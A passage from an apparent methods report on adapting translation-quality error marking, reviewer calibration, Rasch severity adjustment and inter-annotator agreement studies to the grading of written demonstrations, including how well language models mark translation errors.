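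The psychology behind the model is also unsettled. Gladkoff and colleagues draw on the Weber–Fechner law, under which each addition to a stimulus feels smaller than the one before, though they do not claim that readers follow it literally. If the tenth error bothers readers less than the first, they should be more forgiving of long texts, but the buyer reported the opposite. The paper's other explanation fits that report better. Repeated interruptions use up a reader's attention, so errors become harder to tolerate as they accumulate.

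The model scores the radiator answer less harshly, but also makes it easier to pass by padding. The 180-word version scores 83.0 instead of 70.8, which is still a fail, and the 600-word version scores 92.9. The writer needs 211 words to pass instead of 350, and could reach that by adding two sentences about the flat. At this level of strictness, the model would also pass a one-page answer with a single major error, which the buyer wanted to fail.

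Gladkoff and colleagues do not recommend their curve for texts under about 250 words, where they consider any such limit statistically unstable. Many demonstrations are that short, and most of the answers in HaluQuestQA probably were too.

Length is less of a problem when the goal is only to rank models. *LQM* grouped translations into short, medium and long and found that the models' ranking mostly stayed the same across groups, though it changed considerably for two of the dialect pairs.

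### Better rules for short answers

A project can avoid rewarding padding by no longer dividing serious errors by the number of words. There are several ways to do this, and they treat the radiator answer differently:

| Rule | At 180 words | At 600 words | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional limit of 20 points per 1,000 words | Fail | Pass | Padding buys a pass |
| Non-linear limit | Fail | Pass | Padding buys a pass sooner |
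| At most 4 points per answer | Fail | Fail | A long answer can fail for a few typing errors |
| No major errors allowed | Fail | Fail | One disputed severity level decides the result |
| Automatic failure for critical errors, otherwise proportional | Fail | Pass | Major errors can still disappear in a long answer |
| Separate limits for content and language | Fail | Fail | The project has to set and explain two limits |

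Translation research gives some support for counting points per answer. In Kocmi and colleagues' data, the number of major errors in a segment had a correlation of −0.52 with the reviewer's overall score. Dividing that number by the segment's length weakened the correlation to −0.37. The same happened with minor errors and missing text. Reviewers seem to have judged a passage more by the number of errors than by their density. *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026), a study of translated memes, also counts penalties per item, dividing the total by the number of memes or subtitle entries.

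An error limit per answer suits projects whose demonstrations are of similar length. If they range from 50 words to 2,000, the project will need a different limit for each length band, and writers may then pad their work to reach the next band. But only writers whose answers are near a boundary have that incentive, and the project can set the same limit for factual errors in every band.

A cap on major errors is easy to explain and matches the buyer's view that one is enough to fail a page. It differs from Freitag and colleagues' limit of five marked errors per segment, which would leave any further errors in a poor demonstration uncounted. If one major error fails an answer, the result depends on whether reviewers call an error minor or major, and they often disagree.

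Automatic failure for critical errors is worth using in any project, and many translation organisations already use it. When *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) applied this rule to model translations of two works by the ancient physician Galen, the gap between the works' pass rates grew from 11.0 to 24.8 percentage points. But the rule needs material in which reviewers can recognise critical errors. *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* dropped the critical level because it found no meaningful difference between critical and major errors in fluent translations of memes. The distinction should be easier to draw in medical or legal answers than in poems.

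Setting a separate limit for each type of error is the most direct way to deal with the assumption that errors add up. One institution in Gladkoff and colleagues' survey already had different tolerances for style errors and for errors of terminology and accuracy. A single total can conceal a weakness in one area. Among the German translations in Freitag and colleagues' results, the system eTranslation had the best fluency score of any machine but came seventh out of ten for accuracy.

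For demonstrations, a project could count content errors per answer and language errors per 1,000 words, and automatically fail any answer with a critical error. The radiator answer would then score 95.8 for language, with one minor error in 180 words, but fail on content regardless of its length. The separate results would show the writer that the instructions are wrong but the prose is fine. Since the answer needs only two words corrected and one sentence deleted, the project should return it to the writer rather than discard it.

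## How are reviewers trained to mark alike?

If one major error fails a demonstration, the result may depend on which reviewer reads it. Translation organisations try to prevent this through reviewer calibration. They recruit qualified people, give them detailed rules, have them mark the same texts and discuss the differences, and set up a way to settle disputes. But Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) point out in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* that some reviewers may still be harsher than others, even with rigorous training and precise guidelines.

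### Qualifications and written rules

ISO 5060 gives guidance on the competences translation evaluators should have. According to Slator, these include understanding the source language, fluency in the target language, and knowledge of the culture and subject. In *ISO 5060:2024*, Balbo adds experience in classifying errors and notes that evaluators can enter the profession by several routes. A project that grades demonstrations can usually drop the source-language requirement, but subject knowledge becomes more important.

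Reviewers also need rules for the decisions they most often get wrong, which can differ from team to team. The decision trees that Silva and colleagues wrote for Unbabel cover severity as well as error type. Their expert linguist checked existing marks and found the wrong severity in 23.8% of them and the wrong stretch of text in 13.2%. The reviewers of Traditional Chinese chose the wrong type only 7.2% of the time but the wrong severity 43.9% of the time, so more practice with error types would have helped them little. In Korean, where error types were the main problem, reviewers chose the wrong severity 11.6% of the time.

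Teaching reviewers the rules once does not seem to be enough. *Lessons Learned* (Lemos, 2023) describes a training quiz that Unbabel sent to 16 reviewers who regularly mismarked texts after the company changed its typology. Ten completed it, and their comments were very positive. Lemos compared the work of six of them before and after the quiz and concluded that one-off training had not made their marks reliable. One reviewer got only one question wrong but then made more mistakes than before when marking mistranslation and punctuation errors, which suggests that reviewers can know the rules and still fail to apply them. The study was small, had no comparison group and used different texts before and after, so it can't rule out a modest benefit.

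### The translators' exam

The American Translators Association (ATA) has a more thorough system for its certification exam, in which each candidate translates two passages. Under ATA's *Grading Procedure*, two graders mark every exam, which carries a code number instead of the candidate's name. A passage passes with 17 error points or fewer, and the candidate must pass both passages with both graders. If the graders disagree, the exam goes to a third.

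In 2020, ATA had more than 130 graders, nearly all of them working translators with its certification in the language pair they graded. A prospective grader first marks a past exam, using the programme's list of error types and a flowchart for deciding how many points to deduct for each error, then discusses the results with the head of the team for that language pair. Those who do well enough join the team and mark exams alongside its head for a time. All graders can attend further training, including an all-day meeting each spring.

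Graders do much of the calibration before any candidate sees a passage. Each team must keep a bank of six passages per exam year, according to The ATA Chronicle (2022). The graders trim and revise each passage, translate it themselves, and submit it to a panel of experienced colleagues. They then write guidelines for it that list its known difficulties, good and bad solutions to each, and the error type and points for each bad solution. They add new mistakes as candidates make them. With these agreed marks, graders don't have to decide again how serious a familiar mistake is.

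This preparation takes far more time than anything else the graders do, and ATA pays them very little for it. A commercial project would have to pay for that time and would get less use out of each set of guidelines, because many candidates translate the same ATA passage but a demonstration project usually buys one answer per prompt. The closest substitute would be guidelines for a type of prompt, such as questions about medicine doses, with several marked answers as examples.

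Mariana, Cox and Melby (2015), in *The Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) Framework*, had nine novices and two experts mark 29 student translations using ATA-style grading, and concluded that novices could use the method reliably. All 29 were translations of the same news story, however, so the novices had repeated practice with the same difficulties.

ATA's graders have to agree only on whether an exam passes. Two graders could both fail a passage because of entirely different errors, or disagree on the result because one gave it 17 points and the other 18. When ATA still photocopied and mailed its exams, graders who disagreed consulted each other before involving a third, according to an ATA handout. Discussion may well improve the decision, but agreement reached that way can't show how consistent the graders were.

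### The writer's right to contest a mark

An ATA candidate who fails can request a review within two months, but only if each passage received 25 points or fewer. Commercial translation platforms let translators dispute individual marks. Under the procedure in TQAuditor's *Mistakes discussion*, the translator comments on a mark, and the reviewer either lowers its severity or explains it. If they still disagree, the translator can ask for an arbiter, whose score is final.

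Letting writers dispute a reviewer's marks is partly a matter of fairness and partly a way to get information. LILT's *Translators Replying To Reviewers* notes that translators can raise points the reviewer couldn't see. Smartling's *Linguistic Quality Assurance Errors & Arbitration* also treats a dispute as a chance for the reviewer to learn. For example, the writer of a demonstration might have found a recent change in the law that the reviewer missed.

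Disputes are a biased check, though. Writers contest marks that lower their scores, but they have no reason to report an error that the reviewer missed. A reviewer who dislikes arguments could avoid them by marking fewer errors, so the arbiter should also check some answers that nobody has disputed.

### Separating strictness from noise

A reviewer who is always a little harsher than a colleague is easier to correct for than one whose harshness varies from day to day. Once the project team knows the size of a steady difference, it can adjust scores to account for it. Unpredictable differences are noise, which no adjustment to an individual score can remove.

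The many-facet Rasch model, which comes from educational testing, estimates each reviewer's strictness along with the quality of the work. Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)* gives the equation, which in a slightly simplified form is:

log(Pnijk ÷ Pnij(k−1)) = Bn − Di − Cj − Fk

For demonstrations, Pnijk would be the probability that reviewer j puts writer n's work in category k on criterion i. The categories might be "reject", "revise" and "accept", and the criterion might be factual accuracy. Pnij(k−1) is the probability of the next category down. The other terms are:

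- Bn: the quality of the writer's work
- Di: how hard it is to do well on the criterion
- Cj: the reviewer's severity
- Fk: how hard it is to reach category k from the one below

The model needs ratings in ordered categories, so a project would first have to group its penalty totals into bands. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits the same kind of model to ratings of summaries, with one severity for each rater and one for each aspect of quality.

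Suppose there is only one criterion and reviewers simply pass or fail each answer. D and F can then be set to zero, and the log odds of a pass are the writer's quality minus the reviewer's severity. A strict reviewer marks all of writer A's work and a lenient one marks all of writer B's. Both reviewers have also marked a shared set of 20 answers, which for simplicity are all equally good:

| | Strict reviewer | Lenient reviewer |
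|---|---|---|
| Shared set | Passes 10 of 20 | Passes 16 of 20 |
| Writer A | Passes 60% | |
| Writer B | | Passes 75% |

Writer B may seem better only because the reviewers differ in severity. On the shared set, the lenient reviewer's odds of passing an answer were 16 to 4, four times the strict reviewer's odds of 10 to 10. The gap in severity is the natural logarithm of 4, or 1.39. If average severity is 0, the strict reviewer is at +0.69 and the lenient one at −0.69.

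Writer A's pass rate of 60% corresponds to log odds of 0.41. Adding the strict reviewer's 0.69 gives a quality of 1.10. Writer B's pass rate of 75% corresponds to log odds of 1.10, and subtracting 0.69 gives a quality of 0.41. A reviewer of average strictness would pass about 75% of writer A's answers and 60% of writer B's, which reverses their order.

Without a shared set of answers, a project can't tell a strict reviewer from a weak writer. Even with one, 20 answers are too few to be sure. The true ratio between the reviewers' odds of passing an answer could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 16. If they had passed the same proportions of 100 shared answers, the range would be about 2 to 7.5. A project should not change anyone's pay based on only 20 shared answers.

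The model can also help identify other habits. *Detecting and measuring rater effects using many-facet Rasch measurement* (2003) covers randomness, severity that varies with whose work is being marked, a tendency to use only the middle of the scale, and the halo effect, in which a good impression on one criterion raises the marks on others. If a reviewer's ratings fit the model badly, someone should find out why. *Rating the Raters* (2026) treats poor fit as information about the raters, the criteria or the quality being measured, rather than a reason to adjust the model.

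The many-facet Rasch model makes demanding assumptions. It assumes that every reviewer, however strict, is more likely to pass better work, as *A Differential Index Measuring Rater’s Capability in Educational Assessment* (2025) points out. A reviewer who prefers confident errors to cautious but correct answers breaks that assumption. Standard versions also assume that severity stays constant and that all reviewers are equally consistent. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) reviews versions that relax some of these assumptions. In practice severity can drift, and *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends monitoring it.

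### Three ways to make marking more consistent

Translation researchers have also changed how reviewers work. They have tried giving reviewers a second pass over existing marks, showing them two translations side by side, and having software suggest errors first. Agreement rose each time:

| Procedure | Languages | Measure of agreement | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second pass | Chinese–English | F1 for marked characters | 0.31 | 0.37 |
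| Second pass | English–German | F1 for marked characters | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Side by side | Chinese–English | Krippendorff's alpha for the better translation | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Side by side | English–German | Krippendorff's alpha for the better translation | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| Suggested errors | English–German | Rank correlation of overall scores | 0.38 | 0.53 |

The measures differ, so the table can't show which procedure works best.

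Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) studied the second pass in *MQM Re-Annotation*, with 18 professional translators who regularly mark errors. Three of them marked each news translation independently. One then went over their own marks, while the other two swapped theirs. Nobody knew where the marks they received had come from. The figures in the table compare the marks one reviewer made and then rechecked with marks that two other people had produced, so the rise can't come from copying.

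Most of the benefit of a second reading came from finding missed errors. Reviewers kept more than 80% of their own marks unchanged but added 30% to 41% more. When they went over a colleague's marks, they kept 62% to 67% and added 55% to 59%. A project that can't afford another reviewer can therefore benefit from a careful second reading by the same person, though it has to pay for both readings.

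In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had three translators mark each pair of translations side by side. They also checked whether a translator who found the same error in two translations marked the same words both times. This consistency was higher when translators saw the two translations side by side than when they saw one at a time, rising from 27% to 68% for Chinese–English and from 45% to 79% for English–German.

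Some of this gain may not come from the side-by-side display. The researchers collected the single-translation marks in 2023 and the side-by-side marks in 2024, from the same reviewers, who by then had another year of practice. Consistency also rose by about 20 percentage points between translations that the reviewers never saw together. Song and colleagues suggest that making comparisons sharpened the reviewers' standards generally, but practice could also explain the rise. A project that buys one answer per prompt could still use side-by-side marking in training by commissioning a few extra answers.

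Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, tested Error Span Annotation with AI-suggested errors. GPT-4 marked possible errors in English–German translations, and professional translators corrected its marks before scoring each segment. The translators ended up with 1.6 marked errors per segment, against 0.5 when they started from nothing. The time per marked error fell from 71 seconds to 31, largely because GPT-4 had supplied so many of the marks. The time per segment fell only from 58 seconds to 52.

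The extra marks are not necessarily errors that people had missed. Riley and colleagues used the same GPT-4 tool alongside another system, and their reviewers, working alone, found 2.7 times as many errors as the software. The tool marked far more than one group of reviewers and apparently less than the other, perhaps partly because the groups differed in how much they considered worth marking.

Zouhar and colleagues could save a further 24% of the budget by skipping segments in which GPT-4 found no errors. This changed the order of only one pair of translation systems. But reviewers had marked at least one error in about 12% of those segments. Missing these errors hardly affects a system's average score, but a demonstration project that skipped such answers would accept some faulty ones unread. Today's models are much stronger than GPT-4, so each project would have to measure how often its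 own model misses errors.

### When earlier marks mislead

Reviewers who start from existing marks may anchor on them, either by accepting false marks or by overlooking errors that nobody has marked. Riley and colleagues tested whether reviewers would accept false marks by adding fake major errors to one document in each language pair, on words that none of the three original reviewers had marked. Reviewers left 13% of the fake errors unchanged in Chinese–English and 25% in English–German. The unchanged errors were concentrated among a few reviewers, one of whom kept 79%. The median reviewer kept 9% in Chinese–English and 14% in English–German.

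Zouhar and colleagues tested whether reviewers overlook errors by garbling part of a translation and leaving the damage unmarked. Reviewers with suggestions marked the damage 71% of the time, compared with 56% for those without. But they scored the damaged version below the original less often, 76% of the time compared with 86%.

Anchoring also distorts measures of agreement. When Zouhar and colleagues calculated scores from the marked errors instead of asking reviewers for them, the correlation between reviewers rose from 0.33 to 0.67. They attribute the rise to reviewers having started from the same marks. The scores in the table are better evidence because reviewers gave them directly, though the shared marks could have influenced those too. To measure agreement, a project should have reviewers mark independently, and keep second passes for finding missed errors.

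### A protocol for demonstrations

A demonstration project could combine these methods, though no one has tested the combination. A subject expert would check each answer for factual errors, missing content and anything unsuitable for the reader, and a language reviewer would check it for the other types of error. Because the two reviewers look for different things, the project would need at least two people in each role to mark the same answers in order to measure agreement.

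Before each batch, all reviewers independently mark a shared set of perhaps 20 answers. Most should be typical, a few should contain planted errors, and some should have no errors, to catch reviewers who mark errors that aren't there. The project saves these marks before anyone discusses them. The reviewers then discuss their differences and agree on a set of marks with reasons, which becomes a reference for newcomers. PLLuM gave its writers four weeks of training, and reviewers of difficult material may need as much.

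A few answers from earlier shared sets should reappear, unlabelled, in later batches. If a reviewer's marks on them become steadily harsher or milder, the reviewer has drifted. One changed mark is weak evidence of drift, so the project should look at averages over many repeated answers. When some of Zouhar and colleagues' reviewers scored the same segments again two months later without suggestions, their new scores had a correlation of only 0.22 with their old ones.

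During the batch, a second reviewer in the same role marks about one answer in ten without seeing the first reviewer's marks. Answers that could cause serious harm also get a second review, with the first marks visible. If software suggests errors, it should mark the shared set too, so the project can check its agreement and severity as it would for a human reviewer.

When reviewers disagree, each should point to the sentence in the guideline that supports their mark. The result determines what needs to change:

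| What the comparison reveals | What to change |
|---|---|
| The guideline settles the point and one reviewer missed it | The reviewer's mark, with more practice if it keeps happening |
| The guideline settles the point and most reviewers missed it | The guideline, because the rule is unclear or hard to find |
| The guideline is silent, or each reviewer can cite a rule in support | The guideline |
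| The reviewers disagree about a fact | Only the mark, once someone has checked a reliable source |

Suppose an answer about bleeding a radiator doesn't mention boiler pressure. One reviewer marks it as incomplete because some readers will end up with a cold house, and another marks no error because the prompt only asked about the radiator. Both judgments are reasonable, so the guideline should specify whether answers must cover common after-effects. Until it does, the writer should not lose points for the omission. Christopher Kurz and Ilona Wallberg, who worked on the ISO 5060 standard, take the same view of gaps in a translation's specification in Rasmusson's interview with them, *ISO 5060*.

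Agreement can also rise because reviewers have come to miss the same errors. If the most confident person in a discussion wrongly believes that a drug is safe in pregnancy, the others may defer, and the mistake then enters the reference text that newcomers learn from. Every measure of agreement would improve, and the Rasch model would not reveal the problem, because it compares reviewers with one another. An error they all overlook makes the answer look better.

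Planted errors give some protection if someone outside the team chooses them. If the team chooses them, they will test only for mistakes it already knows about. The project should also occasionally have an outside expert mark a sample without seeing the team's marks or its reference texts. If the expert finds errors that the whole team missed, the team should correct its reference texts and recheck similar answers it has already accepted.

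## How far do trained reviewers agree?

Two trained reviewers who mark the same translation often have only about half of their marks in common. They can still give it similar scores, so a single agreement figure may not show whether they agree on the marks, the scores or both.

Suppose an answer states that the First World War ended in 1919. One reviewer marks the year as a major factual error, because the fighting stopped in November 1918. Another recalls that Germany signed the peace treaty in 1919, and marks the whole sentence as a minor error that could confuse a beginner. A third marks nothing. The reviewers disagree about whether the answer contains an error. The two who see one also disagree about its location, type and severity, so their scores differ too.

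A project should measure agreement on each of these five points separately, because the remedies differ. For example, reviewers who find the same errors but weigh them differently need clearer severity rules, while those who find different errors may need more time or a second reading.

### Agreement between people

Some of the most detailed recent figures come from *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, in which Almaghout, Federmann and Gao of Apple compared independent marks on three collections of translations. The first, from the 2023 WMT conference, contains English–German and Chinese–English translations with MQM marks from three separate rounds of reviewers. Its English passages average 144 words, about the length of a short demonstration. The second is Apple's own collection of web pages in 70 language pairs, with two rounds of MQM marks. The third, from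 the 2025 WMT conference, covers 14 language pairs and has two rounds of ESA marks.

For the web pages, Apple hired an agency to recruit and train reviewers who were fluent in the source language and had a native-level command of the target language. Several people shared the work in each round, and each passage had a different reviewer in the second round than in the first.

The table gives F1 scores between rounds of human marks. Two marks count as overlapping if they share even one character, which is a generous rule. They match on type or severity if they overlap and have the same label.

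| What the reviewers agreed on | WMT 2023 | Web pages | WMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The passage has no errors | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| Overlapping marks | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Exact characters marked | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| Major errors | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Minor errors | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Mistranslation | 0.37 | 0.29 | |
| Missing content | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Awkward style | 0.19 | 0.13 | |
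| Spelling | 0.14 | 0.17 | |

The scores for types and severity levels reflect both missed errors and differences in how reviewers classify the errors they find. For example, the F1 for minor errors falls when one reviewer overlooks an error that another calls minor, and also when both find the error but one calls it major. An F1 of 0.33 therefore doesn't mean that reviewers who found the same error agreed on its severity only a third of the time.

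Agreement that a passage was free of errors was very low in both MQM collections. Almaghout and colleagues attribute this to the length of the passages and to disputes over minor errors. Reviewers can disagree about whether a nearly perfect translation several paragraphs long is clean because of one debatable phrase. The 2025 figure is much higher, but it is an F1 score, which does not correct for chance. If two reviewers each called a random 10% of passages clean, their F1 would average about 0.10, and at 47% it would average about 0.47. Without knowing how many passages the reviewers called clean, we can't tell whether they agreed more than they would have by chance.

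Reviewers agreed more on major errors than on minor ones in both WMT collections, but on the web pages they agreed more on minor errors.

Reviewers agreed little more on scores than on the errors they marked. On the 2023 set, Krippendorff's alpha for the MQM scores was well below 0.667, the usual minimum for tentative conclusions. On the web pages, it was below that minimum for nearly every language pair, with a few exceptions such as Russian and Chinese into English. Almaghout and colleagues say that 0.667 may be an unrealistic standard for such a difficult and subjective task, and that researchers have not yet established a better one.

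English into Egyptian Arabic was an exception in the 2025 data, with an alpha above 0.90 between human reviewers. Agreement was high because about 60% of the translations were in Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, an obvious fault that the guidelines required reviewers to score as zero.

In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) tested how well one person's scores could identify translations that another had scored below 10 out of 100. The F1 score was 98% for Egyptian Arabic and 86% for Serbian, where some systems had used the wrong script, but 24% for Estonian and 13% for Russian.

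### Language models as reviewers

Almaghout and colleagues also gave the passages to four language models: Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B. Each model received an adapted version of the human guidelines, without worked examples. On the 2023 set, the models' marks matched people's marks less well than people's marks matched one another, with a few exceptions:

| F1 on the WMT 2023 set | Between people | Between a model and people |
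|---|---|---|
| Overlapping marks | 0.51 | 0.39 to 0.44 |
| Major errors | 0.45 | 0.31 to 0.43 |
| Minor errors | 0.33 | 0.12 to 0.17 |
| Mistranslation | 0.37 | 0.32 to 0.37 |
| Awkward style | 0.19 | 0.01 to 0.13 |
| Punctuation | 0.28 | 0.02 to 0.06 |

The models came close to people on mistranslation but did much worse on minor errors, especially punctuation. At least 80% of the character positions they gave for errors did not match the words they had quoted, so the researchers had to search each text for the quoted words.

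For scores, whether a model agreed with people better than people agreed with one another depended on the languages. On the web pages, Gemini did significantly better in 25 of the 70 language pairs and significantly worse in seven. Twenty of those 25 were pairs without English, the group in which people agreed with one another least. DeepSeek did better in three pairs and worse in 55. Almaghout and colleagues warn against treating a model as a substitute for people because it exceeds such low human agreement.

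All four models gave high scores to otherwise accurate translations that were in Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, even though their instructions included the rule about the wrong variety. A model that reviews demonstrations could similarly approve a fluent, correct answer that breaks one of the project's explicit rules.

The gap was even wider in WMT's 2025 competition, where the best automatic systems reached a character-level F1 of 9% to 13%, compared with 47% for people, according to Almaghout and colleagues. The two rounds of human marks had almost the same overall error rate, 33.6% and 32.5% in Lavie and colleagues' figures. People therefore reached only 47% because they marked errors in different places or at different severity levels, not because one round was much stricter than the other.

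Part of the models' difficulty comes from the format in which they have to report errors. Yeom, Ryu and colleagues (2025), in *Tagged Span Annotation for Detecting Translation Errors in Reasoning LLMs*, had OpenAI's o3 mark errors in translations from WMT's 2024 conference and changed only the output format. The F1 score was 19.7% when the model quoted the faulty words, 22.6% when it gave character positions and 27.1% when it put numbered tags around the errors. The scoring gave half credit for the right location with the wrong severity, and it ignored omissions.

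Much stronger models were available by late 2026, so these figures are not an upper limit for automatic review. The newer results mostly concern the ranking of whole translation systems. *CompactQE*, by Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues, found that open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters matched human rankings better than older, purpose-built metrics. WMT's organisers seem to have reached a similar view, since *Hy-MT3* (2026) cites their 2026 findings under the subtitle "Compact open models are competitive quality evaluators". But a ranking averages over many passages, so a model can rank systems well and still mark the wrong words in a single text.

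Any such result also needs to be compared with how far human reviewers agree on the same texts. *Who Watches the Watchmen?* collected 18,800 human error-span annotations on news and two technical fields, using the same reviewers throughout. Automatic metrics seemed to handle the unfamiliar fields well, with agreement of up to 0.69, but most of this robustness disappeared once the study took agreement between people into account.

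WMT (2026) introduced a task much closer to grading demonstrations, in which systems decide whether a passage is free of errors. The organisers mention filtering training data for language models as one use. But the right answers come from human reviewers, who agreed poorly on this same question in the MQM collections.

### Similar scores from different marks

Mariana and colleagues' study of ATA-style grading included nine novices who had advanced French, no formal training in translation and less than an hour of instruction. They differed consistently in strictness. On a scale from 0 to 9, the strictest gave an average score of 4 and the most lenient an average of 8. The "rater separation reliability" of 0.97 reflects these consistent differences, not agreement between the novices. The study's conclusion that novices could use the method reliably depends on adjusting their scores for the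 differences in strictness.

All the novices and both experts graded one translation in common. The experts gave it 66.9% and 58.3%, so both would have failed it under a pass mark equivalent to ATA's (about 82%). But the experts had not always marked the same types of error. The novices' average of 61.6% was close to the experts' 62.6%, although the novices' individual scores varied more. With only two experts and one text, this is weak evidence that novices can replace experts.

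Kunilovskaya (2015), in *How Far Do We Agree on the Quality of Translation?*, measured location, type and severity separately. Two translation teachers used a written manual to mark 27 student translations from English into Russian. They then discussed the results, revised the list of error types and agreed on a reference translation of a new text, before marking 17 student translations of it. The F1 scores below follow from the published counts:

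| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Errors each teacher marked | 630 and 448 | 447 and 433 |
| Errors marked in the same place | 343 | 310 |
| F1 for location | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Same broad type (content or language) | 80.5% | 78.1% |
| Same severity level | 34.8% | 59.7% |

When the teachers marked the same place, they usually agreed on whether the error concerned content or language. After a discussion, this agreement did not improve, but the teachers were more similar in strictness and agreed more on severity. Before the discussion, one teacher called 102 errors critical and the other 30. The texts also changed between the two rounds, so the discussion may not explain all of the improvement.

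An untrained third reviewer also marked the 17 translations. All three reviewers had only 109 error locations in common, about a quarter of what each teacher had marked. Yet their grades had an alpha of 0.734 when they scored the translations on a 20-point scale using their own judgement instead of a formula. Checking only the grades would therefore greatly overestimate how much the reviewers agreed about errors.

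Kunilovskaya's reviewers agreed less about the best translations than about the worst. Among the 17 translations, alpha was 0.607 for the bottom ten and 0.265 for the top ten, though three translations must be in both groups. In a separate translation contest with 70 entries, the three most consistent jurors had an alpha of 0.425 for the bottom ten and 0.127 for the top ten.

Her explanation is that bad translations resemble one another, whereas good ones contain more unusual choices for reviewers to disagree about. There may also be a statistical reason. If scores for the best translations were more tightly bunched than scores for the worst, chance would produce less disagreement among them, and alpha would be lower even if reviewers differed by the same number of points.

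### What happens when reviewers take longer

In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues suspect that much published marking is too quick, and criticise median times of under a minute per passage for both ESA and MQM. They had two new groups re-mark English–Russian translations from WMT's 2024 conference, with eight versions of each of 497 passages. An in-house group of native Russian speakers with advanced English used ESA. The other group, 13 professional translators who had passed tests and interviews, used RATE, the method the researchers had developed.

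| Reviewers | Median time per passage | Errors per passage | Share of the translators' errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMT's original reviewers | 34 seconds | 0.65 | 21% |
| In-house group | 2 min 28 s | 3.34 | 52% |
| Professional translators | 6 min 19 s | 4.66 | |

The in-house translators used the same method as WMT's reviewers but took about four times as long and marked five times as many errors. Popov and colleagues conclude that the choice of reviewers may matter more than the method. The extra marks seem to reflect real differences in quality, because scores calculated from the in-house marks statistically distinguished all eight versions, while WMT's original marks separated them into only four groups.

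However, the groups differed in skill and instructions as well as time, so the data don't isolate the effect of more time. Popov and colleagues acknowledge that ideally the same people would have used every method, but they could not afford this.

Reviewers who find more errors also don't necessarily agree on them. The professional translators' marks overlapped only 65% of the in-house group's errors, and the in-house group's marks overlapped only 52% of the translators' errors. When three members of the in-house group marked every passage, the overlap between two of them averaged 59%. Even that may be too high, because the calculation checks one reviewer's errors against another's marks and counts a passage as complete overlap if the first reviewer marked no errors.

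### Is the cause language or procedure?

Lommel and colleagues, several of whom helped to develop MQM, regard low agreement on short texts as a property of language rather than a defect. They argue that a text conveys its author's meaning imperfectly, and that readers interpret it according to their own education, culture and experience. They cite research from 2014 in which linguists disagreed about the extent, type and severity of errors, and deny that poor qualifications or technical problems caused the disagreement. But they expect trained reviewers to agree on larger samples, and accept that training and continuous checks improve agreement.

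Popov and colleagues attribute disagreement more to procedure, citing hurried marking, reviewers with too little expertise and over-complicated lists of error types. Almaghout and colleagues recognise that the task is difficult but also call for clearer guidelines, better training and less tiring work. They found that agreement between the two rounds of human review was around zero or below for English into Hindi and Thai, while Gemini agreed much better with one round than with the other. They suspect that something went wrong in one of the rounds. Attributing the low agreement to ambiguity would have hidden such a problem.

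Agreement figures alone can't show whether reviewers differ because they miss errors or because they judge the same phrases differently. Suppose a text contains ten undeniable errors and each of two reviewers independently notices half of them. On average, each makes five marks, 2.5 of which coincide, so the F1 is about 0.5. Now suppose the text contains ten debatable phrases, and both reviewers notice all ten but each objects to a random half. The F1 is again about 0.5. More careful reading would improve agreement only in the first case.

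There is good evidence that reviewers overlook clear errors. In a study by Zouhar and colleagues, unaided reviewers missed nearly half of the damage in deliberately garbled translations. If they missed ordinary errors just as often, that alone could explain an F1 of around 0.5.

The spelling figures also suggest that ambiguity in language is not the main problem. Lommel and colleagues make an exception for trivial spelling mistakes, which they think reviewers can measure accurately. If ambiguity were the main problem, spelling should therefore have had some of the highest agreement in Almaghout and colleagues' data, but its F1 was only 0.14 on the 2023 set and 0.17 on the web pages. Some reviewers may have put the same mistake under another type, such as grammar, but that would be a problem with the typology or the training rather than with ambiguity.

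Some of the difference between reviewers is real disagreement. In Riley and colleagues' study, reviewers who were shown another reviewer's marks kept only about two-thirds of them. The low agreement on awkward style also fits Lommel and colleagues' account, because competent readers can differ about whether a phrase sounds natural.

A demonstration project could separate the two causes with fairly little work. After two reviewers mark an answer independently, each would see the marks that only the other made and accept or reject them. Accepting a mark suggests that the reviewer overlooked the problem, while rejecting it suggests that the two reviewers judge it differently. The project should mix in some false marks to catch reviewers who accept everything.

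A larger experiment could have the same reviewers grade similar answers, with a randomly assigned limit of one, three or six minutes for each. If agreement rose with time and then levelled off, the remaining disagreement would have to come from something other than haste. Repeating the experiment with more training or clearer guidelines would show how much of that disagreement was also due to the review procedure.

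Reviewers can also mark the same text twice. Zouhar and colleagues included duplicate translations in their side-by-side study to check whether each reviewer would rate both copies alike. If reviewers contradict their own earlier marks almost as often as they contradict one another's, differences in education and culture can't be the main cause of their disagreement.

### What to expect with demonstrations

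The translation evidence suggests that reviewers will agree least on demonstrations by good writers, which should contain few errors, most of them minor. Translation reviewers often agreed poorly under those conditions. This is an inference, since no one seems to have published independent error marks on paid demonstrations. The nearest evidence is from HaluQuestQA, where experts agreed only weakly on which of two answers was better.

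Suppose a demonstration has one minor error, and each reviewer independently has an even chance of marking it. Half the time, two reviewers will disagree about whether the answer is error-free. If the project pays a bonus for error-free answers and uses one reviewer, the writer has an even chance of losing the bonus. A count of minor errors is therefore a poor way to compare good writers unless it covers a lot of work, and a second reviewer should confirm a minor error before it reduces a writer's pay.

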